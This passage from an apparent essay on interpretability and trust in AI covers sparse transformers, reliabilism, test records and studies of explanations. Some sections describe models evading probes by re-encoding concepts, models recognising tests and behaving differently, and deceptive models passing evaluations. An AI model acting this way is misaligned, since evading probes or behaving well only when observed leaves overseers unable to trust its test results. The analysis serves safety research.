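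Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent even when the genders were the same, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of the circuits from those runs used the opposite of the second name's gender, so they failed when the genders were the same.

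Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter on the post suggests searching for the most damaging combination of removed nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. They remove a weight, see which predictions change, and have a language model describe where the weight matters. They then test the description on text that the language model hasn't seen, by restoring the weight only in the places it describes. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, the description passes if restoring the weight in those places undoes at least 0.0075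 of the increase and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 0.0025.

| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the best comparison, because those models share an architecture and training data. Sparse training clearly helped, but about 90 percent of the remaining weights in Drori's sparse model still had no short description that worked.

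### Using a model's representations to train it

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes changing what a network learns instead of how it is built. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang will get better at mathematics but also start talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can show which features an update would strengthen, and Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the mathematics and reject the slang. Simply removing the direction that represents pirate slang from the gradient fails, because the model learns to represent the slang in another way.

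Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, turn this idea into a penalty:

task loss + λ × violation

The violation can measure how much an unwanted concept appears in the model's answers or activations, or how much the model relies on that concept. These measures are different, since a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

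The cow-and-camel model shows how a penalty on reliance works. Its output was w₁s + w₂b, where s is the animal's shape and b the background, so w₂ is the effect of the background. The loss becomes

(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²

Ordinary gradient descent stopped at (0.1, 0.3), where the first term is zero but the second is 0.09λ. Only the weights (1, 0) make both terms zero, so training on the photographs now produces the shape model, even though none of them shows a cow on sand.

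In a real network, researchers have to find a direction in the activations that represents the background and penalise its effect on the output. Fel and colleagues did this for a bird classifier whose training photographs always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background rose to the maximum the test allows. In language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, with no change to the training data.

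These results suggest that shortcuts depend heavily on the objective, because the same architecture and optimiser can learn a better rule with a loss that rewards it. Such a loss doesn't make the network as a whole easier to read, and people have to know which concept it should penalise.

### When the probe becomes the target

The main worry is that training against a probe will make the probe unreliable. Gradient descent can lower a probe's score by reducing the bad behaviour or by changing how the activations represent it. In the second case, developers would see a low score from a model that still misbehaves. Fel and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models learned to evade a probe in this way.

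Suppose c is 1 when a model is cheating on a task and −1 when it isn't, and a probe reads c from the first of two activations, (c, 0). Training could move the concept to the second activation, giving (0, c). The old probe would then output zero, but a new linear probe would find c. Training could also produce (u, u × c), where u is randomly 1 or −1. No linear probe can recover c from these activations, because c now depends on whether the two have the same sign, as in the XOR problem. A probe that multiplies the two activations can still recover it. Fel and colleagues observed both kinds of change, as well as cases where the concept disappeared from the layer.

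Goodfire replies that careful training avoids most of the damage. One method is to feed the new model's answers to a frozen copy of the original model and run the probe on that copy. The new model can then lower the probe's score only by changing its answers, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this reduced false statements over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

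The experiments by Fel and colleagues partly support this reply. When they let gradients pass through the probe's score, cheating fell but the original probe became much less reliable. When they blocked those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable. In most of their settings, a new linear probe could still find the concept after training.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. For example, if both rely on linear probes, the same hidden representation could defeat both.

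So far, this evidence comes mainly from Goodfire's own researchers, who studied behaviours they already knew how to recognise. They could train a new probe because they had labelled examples of each behaviour. A developer worried about a form of deception that nobody has noticed yet would have no examples to train a probe on.

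## Is a good test record enough to trust an opaque model?

Most people who depend on a neural network can't examine it, and even its developers can explain only part of what it does. They usually have a test record instead, made by running the model on many cases and checking its answers. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies believing an opaque model's next answer. Others think we also need to know how the model reached it, at least when the stakes are high.

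### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust using the idea of a contract, which is any model behaviour that a person counts on, such as correct diagnoses from a certain kind of scan, or loan decisions that don't depend on race. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe that it will and accept the risk that it won't.

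A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust in the model is warranted only if it is caused by this trustworthiness. In principle, we can test this by making the model better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic program because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if its accuracy fell, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is accurate.

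Warranted trust can come from understanding a model's reasoning and finding it sensible, or from observing its behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies, and the second to trusting one with a long history of correct diagnoses. If we trust a model for its behaviour, we are trusting the evaluation, so the test cases must have correct labels and be representative, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the score must measure what we care about.

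Philosophers also debate whether trusting an AI system requires some "extra factor" that merely relying on it does not. Juan Manuel Durán, who has reviewed this debate, notes that some philosophers resist the idea of trusting AI systems at all. But people who only rely on a model still need a good reason to believe its answers.

### Justified by reliable results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that we can be justified in believing the output of a large computer simulation even though nobody can check every step behind it. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief in a result is justified if a reliable process produced the result, and that a process is reliable if it gives true results most of the time.

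The theory adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Goldman required only that the process be reliable, even if no one could show that it was. Durán and Formanek also want reasons to believe it is reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. Scientists can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. They can also see whether differently built models agree, look at the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

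Researchers compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing local populations connected by travel. Both gave very similar peak times, although the second showed 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected because it assumed that people mix evenly. Since the models were so different, the similar results are a reason to believe the timing.

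Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning, but some of the reasons for trusting a simulation are weaker for a learned model. A simulation usually starts from equations that scientists chose for a reason, so they can check the program against those equations. Nobody has such equations for identifying pneumonia in an X-ray. Agreement between networks is also less convincing if they learned from the same data. The four image networks that relied on handwritten digits and ignored the photographs of cars and trucks agreed with one another because they had all learned the same shortcut.

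Most of the support for trusting a neural network therefore has to come from its test results and from reasons to think the tests are reliable. Those reasons may need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has one of the strongest records. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and that a high fraction are very accurate when compared with data. He thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. But he doesn't treat the general question as settled. He discusses the justification of AI results separately from trust and from the value of interpretability, and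 describes the epistemology of AI as not yet an established field.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors have long used drugs that work without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations too much. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten drugs that enter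 development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

Demanding explanations can lead to deaths if it makes hospitals choose less accurate models. Suppose 100 of the patients a hospital scans each year have cancer. If an opaque model finds 95 of the cancers and a readable one finds 90, the hospital will miss five more cancers a year by choosing the readable one. This harm arises only when the opaque model is more accurate, and Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data.

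This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation in every case, but the evidence for aspirin and lithium differs from the evidence for most neural networks. A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't, so it measures whether the treatment helps. The usual test of a medical network measures whether its answers match the labels on stored images. A network could do very well on such a test without helping patients, for example if it mostly finds tumours that doctors would have found anyway. The medical precedent supports careful trials of what happens when people use a model, which is a much higher standard than a good benchmark score.

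### Relying on other people

We also rely on people whose reasoning we can't inspect. An experienced doctor may judge that a treatment is too risky for a patient because of their age or other illnesses, but be unable to say exactly how these factors were weighed. An equally qualified doctor might disagree. We accept such judgements because of the doctor's training and past results.

In some ways, a model is easier to check than a doctor. Developers can run it on thousands of cases, repeat the test after every change, and give identical copies to other testers.

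But the same exam result justifies broader trust in a doctor than in a neural network, because we can also draw on everything else we know about people. We can assume that a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia correctly in hundreds of X-rays isn't doing it by recognising a metal token. A network can get the same score that way, and can make mistakes that no doctor would make.

Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI causes trouble for a common view of how scientists rely on one another. On that view, a researcher can use results they don't fully understand because they trust colleagues who do. If a network is essentially opaque, no colleague understands everything it learned from its data, so the researcher has nobody to trust in this way.

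*Of opaque oracles* disagrees and offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. The example is a good one because biologists can measure a protein's structure and compare it with the prediction. They need to trust the colleagues who make the measurements, but those colleagues don't need to understand the network. The argument is weaker where nobody can check the answers independently, or can check them only after someone has suffered the consequences.

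### An argument from unfamiliar cases

The most common objection to relying on a test record is that the model will meet new kinds of cases. We can set it out in four steps:

1. A test record is evidence about cases like the ones tested.
2. In use, the model will meet cases that differ from those.
3. If the model is opaque, people can't tell which differences will affect its answers.
4. So the record alone can't tell people which new cases they can trust the model with.

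The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, but they are not equally secure.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Even for cases like the ones tested, a record without any failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

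(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed once in every 1,000 cases would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a program that suggests films. But at that rate, a chatbot that answers a million medical questions a day would give about 1,000 bad answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

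The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 300 questions and phrase each one ten ways, they have 3,000 trials, but the model may treat all ten versions of a question alike. In the worst case, they have only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 100.

Choosing a model by its test results can also make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company tests 20 models on 3,000 cases each and releases one that passes them all. If each model fails once in 1,000 cases on average, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass by luck. The company can avoid this error by testing the chosen model again on new cases.

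Most importantly, the bound applies only if the cases in use resemble the test cases. Suppose a network always fails on scans from one type of machine, which produced 1 in 1,000 of the scans available for testing. A random sample of 3,000 scans has a 5 percent chance of including none from that machine. If a new hospital uses that machine for a tenth of its patients, the network could have a perfect test record and still fail on a tenth of the patients there. If the test collection has no scans from that machine at all, testing on more scans from the collection will never reveal the problem.

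So the first step of the argument is sound. Someone who understood the model might have reason to expect it to work on other cases too, but that reason would come from their understanding, not from the model's test record.

### Can people keep to the tested cases?

Whether a model will meet new kinds of cases depends on how people use it. A factory that photographs identical parts under the same lamp can keep its conditions almost constant. A hospital has less control, because it buys new machines and its patients change. People can ask a general chatbot anything, so its developers can't list or test all the cases it will meet.

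Developers can reduce the problem by restricting a model to the conditions they tested, or by continuing to test it in use. Jacovi and colleagues consider data from actual use the most representative evidence, although people can't choose which cases it includes and often don't know the right answers. A hospital may learn from a later biopsy whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

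The second step is therefore true of many uses but not all. A long record can be enough for a narrow use under stable conditions.

### Which differences matter?

The argument depends on opacity only for the claim that people can't tell which differences between cases will affect the model's answers. Cases always differ in some way, but most differences are harmless. For example, we don't expect a network trained on Monday's X-rays to fail on Tuesday's.

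People can often see from a readable model where it might fail. The cow-and-camel model gives the animal's shape a weight of 0.1 and the background a weight of 0.3, so it will obviously have trouble with a cow on sand. With an opaque model, testers have to guess. They can photograph cows on sand, on snow or indoors, but they may not think of the property that the network uses. Underspecification, as in the earlier results, makes this worse because two copies of a network can do equally well on images from familiar cameras and differ on images from a new one.

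Jacovi and colleagues give an example in which an explanation helps without making the model more accurate. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, and an explanation shows that it is right for 80 percent of one group of applicants and 20 percent of another group of the same size. A loan officer could then rely on it for the first group.

Separate test scores for the two groups would have shown the same thing, but only if the testers had thought to compare those groups. There are far too many ways to group applicants for anyone to test them all. Understanding a model is useful here mainly because it helps testers work out which groups to compare.

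Still, the third step is too strong. People can test which differences affect an opaque model, for instance by covering the metal token on an X-ray. They may also know a lot about which conditions tend to cause problems for similar models. But they can't rule out that the model is affected by a difference nobody has thought of. Explanations of large networks can't rule this out either, because they omit parts of the network that may matter on new inputs.

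On this argument, a test record may therefore still be enough in some cases, but it justifies less trust as the range of uses grows. When the model is opaque, it can also be hard to tell which uses that trust extends to.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

A model can also pass a representative test and still be dangerous to use. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia typically went straight to intensive care. The extra treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients, so a neural network trained on medical records learned that asthma patients were at lower risk of dying.

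This prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care, and further records from the same hospitals would confirm it. But if a hospital used the network to decide which patients could go home, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had made the prediction true. The network's developers preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight for asthma.

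The test arguably measured the wrong thing. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the contract was to identify the patients who need care, but the score measured how well the network predicted deaths among patients who had already received it. A trial that let the network decide who was admitted would have exposed the mistake, but some patients might have died. Reading the model revealed it before anyone was harmed. This is an advantage of understanding over testing, although it depends on someone noticing that the weight for asthma looks wrong.

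### What people are owed

People judged by a model may have a complaint even if the model is almost always right. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that reliability doesn't provide moral justification in certain high-stakes areas. A judge who keeps someone in prison because of a model's score may have good statistical grounds to believe it, but the prisoner can still ask which facts about them led to the decision, and whether those facts are true and relevant.

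Humphreys has raised a related objection to reliabilism. He thinks that if a face recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect but then accuses an innocent person, that one mistake can be serious enough for us to stop calling the program reliable, even though it hardly changes the error rate. One could respond by counting only serious errors and setting a much lower limit on their rate. But the lower the limit, the more trials without a serious error it takes to show that a model meets it.

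A bank can sometimes give people reasons for a network's decision without understanding the network. If it rejects an application, it can change the stated income, run the model again and tell the applicant whether a higher income would have changed the decision. That answer is true and useful, and it doesn't require access to the network's activations. But it doesn't show whether it was fair to consider income, or whether the model uses income as a stand-in for something else. The bank also remains responsible for justifying its choice to use the model.

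Some laws already require reasons for decisions. Lenders, for example, must be able to explain mortgage decisions, which can prevent them from using opaque models no matter how well the models perform.

### Models that recognise tests

An X-ray classifier computes the same output for the same image in testing and in use. So far we have assumed that all models are like this, but recent language models can often recognise that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

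In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests would greatly weaken its test record. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 percent of them. Then only about 120 of 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40.

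The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. Such a model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

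Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored how much this awareness had shaped the model's actions. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 in 43 percent of the transcripts, the level at which the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36 percent.

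cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without one, we can't correct the test results. We would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is exactly what is hard to observe in a test. Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, or suppress the internal representation of being tested, which brought out misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

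### Looking inside for deception

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the limits of testing are a reason to look inside models. Training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. A deceptive model could behave well to pass its tests, so good behaviour is poor evidence that it isn't deceptive. He compares relying on such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. We might learn something from how they answer, but we shouldn't depend on it.

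He adds that opacity makes the danger hard to prove as well as hard to rule out. Researchers can't catch a model planning a deception if they can't read its plans, so people are left arguing over theories that some find compelling and others absurd.

Amodei's long-term goal is something like a brain scan for AI that would be very likely to reveal problems such as dishonesty, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come too late.

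His argument that behaviour can't show whether a model is trustworthy is convincing if the model can recognise tests and has a reason to hide something. It gives no reason to distrust AlphaFold 2, whose record doesn't depend on any intentions. But interpretability may not work in every case where testing fails.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, agrees with Amodei that behavioural tests can miss deception. But it says it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures. It warns that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. A safety team that finds no sign of deception might release a model it would otherwise have kept back. The University of Oxford's announcement of the survey reports the researchers' view that understanding how models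 work is not by itself a solution to AI safety.

The results described earlier give some support to these doubts. Sparse autoencoders lose part of the computation, and circuits that pass every test on familiar inputs can fail on others. Finding a representation of deception can be strong evidence of a problem, especially if changing the representation changes the model's behaviour. But a high degree of assurance that there is no problem depends on failing to find such a representation, which is much weaker evidence because the model might represent deception in a way that the tool doesn't detect.

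The more modest goal of identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would also fall well short of high assurance. If a deceptive plan depended on a single concept, a tool that met this goal would miss it about 19 percent of the time. Such a tool could still be very useful alongside other safeguards. If ordinary tests miss a tenth of dangerous models and the tool misses a fifth, together they miss only 2 percent if their failures are independent. The failures may not be independent, since a model that hides its intentions well from testers might also be harder to interpret.

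Another safeguard is to have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. This doesn't require understanding the network's internals, but the AI Security Institute finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

An interpretability tool that looks for flaws in models would need a test record too. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Suppose researchers repeated this with 30 different flawed models and a tool found the flaw every time. By the same formula as before, the tool could still miss up to about one flaw in ten. That bound would hold only if the planted flaws resemble those that training produces by itself.

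## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

The pneumonia network from the previous section comes from the best-known case in which reading a model may have prevented harm. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable model with one weight per input.

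*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the asthma problem was discovered through a less accurate model made of readable rules, not by studying the network. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying, and the developers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real because asthma patients received intensive care. The patients would have lost that care if a model had sent them home. Caruana (2017) adds that they tended to seek help sooner.

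The developers could have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma input, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective. The developers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct the pattern in that model.

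Their caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a readable additive model that was nearly as accurate as the earlier neural network. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana's team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

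The people who caught these patterns examined a whole model before anyone used it, and they knew enough medicine to find the patterns odd. A doctor who gets one prediction with an explanation has a harder job, and most experiments study a situation closer to the doctor's.

### More trust or better judgement

An explanation can make people follow a model more often, or it can help them follow it at the right times. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person makes the final decisions:

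| Effect of the explanation | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68 |
| More trust | 80% | 50% | 74 |
| Better judgement | 70% | 10% | 74 |

Accuracy rises by six points in both cases, but in the middle row the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who always followed the model's advice would make 80 correct decisions. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and a survey about trust can't settle the question. For example, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and linked perceived explainability to trust through users' sense of understanding. It acknowledges that its design can't show whether their reliance was appropriate.

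Trusting a model more can improve some decisions and worsen others. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found in an experiment that dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept correct advice when their own first judgement was wrong, but less likely to stick with a correct judgement when the advice was wrong.

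### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a transparent model helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight, and both versions gave the same predictions for typical apartments. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

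People who saw those two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on typical apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input version, even though following it would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the model, but their estimates didn't reflect this.

One test apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom, and people who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned about the unusual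 combination of rooms.

The researchers had used the weights to design this trap, since $350,000 per bathroom will clearly overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. People who were looking for the model's weak point could therefore find it by reading the weights, but the participants received a flat payment and had little reason to look.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paid people for correct answers and used a model that wasn't much more accurate than the participants. In earlier studies, the model usually was. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the model 87 percent, and people with the model's help 75 percent, so any explanation that made people follow the model more often would have looked useful.

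Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw the model's answer with its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer.

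On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the supporting words were highlighted too. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them. They generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, where highlighting helped people reject wrong answers, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

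### When checking is easier than doing

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, consciously or not, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will skip it and accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance (agreeing with the AI when it is wrong) when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

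They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that picked one of four exits from a maze and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. Describing the path in words ("left, left, up") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because following the directions was tedious.

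When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents.

These results help explain the earlier failures, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. An unbroken path to an exit is correct however the AI found it, so people can use the explanation to check the answer without knowing anything about the model, even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model worked. A mathematical proof can be checked in the same way. But when an explanation highlights a patch of an X-ray, a doctor can see where the patch is and still not know whether the diagnosis is right.

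### Newer studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received only the predictions by just 0.09. If scores on a task typically vary by 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point.

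Even this may overstate the benefit, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in studies with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored the inputs, showed similar examples or described a change that would alter the prediction. These are averages over many tasks, so they don't rule out larger benefits in cases like the hard mazes.

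Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which may be easier to read but also more persuasive when wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations didn't improve people's accuracy on average. People relied more on the AI's predictions, and this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The result fits the "more trust" row of the table, except that accuracy didn't improve.

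*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for an AI that combined different types of data. Explanations in words slightly raised the rate of appropriate reliance, which counts both accepting right advice and correcting wrong advice. The rate rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Giving separate advice measurably reduced how often people corrected wrong advice, but adding explanations did not.

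Giving people the evidence behind an answer, as well as an argument for it, may help them judge when to rely on a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. We can't tell from this correlation whether evidence makes people more careful or careful people look for evidence. Some participants did treat logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

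The same explanation can also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking, but increased it among those who do. When the AI was right, explanations improved accuracy.

Most experiments don't show whether people could learn with practice when to rely on a model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies and found only 10 in which any participants learned whether their decisions had been correct. None compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't. A doctor who works with a system for years and sees what happens to patients might use explanations better than someone who tries it for twenty minutes in an online experiment.

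### What four grandmasters learned

People might also learn what a model has discovered about a subject, and then rely on their own judgement. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

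The researchers looked for concepts in the network's activations. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines from its search, and tried to find a direction that separated the two at every step. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that fitted the activations from human games as well as those from AlphaZero's own games.

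Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
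| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, their success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible.

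Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help rule out the second possibility. The researchers used such a control when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters. The scores may also miss some learning. According to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

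If the improvement is real, people can learn some of the concepts a network uses without following how it computes. The grandmasters studied examples, without seeing any activations or being given a name or description for any concept. But the researchers needed the activations to choose those examples, so looking inside the network was still useful.

The study didn't test whether the grandmasters became better at recognising AlphaZero's mistakes, and knowing a model's best ideas may not help much with that. The preprint cites evidence that small, deliberate changes to a position can mislead AlphaZero. A player wouldn't discover this weakness by studying its strongest moves.

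Learning about the world from a model is harder when people can't test the patterns it has learned as easily as they can test a chess move. In the additive pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity or health insurance at retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They also warn that the second jump could be an artefact of the model. Training on another sample of patients would help show whether it is real, but researchers would have to find out how doctors treated patients over 85 to explain it.
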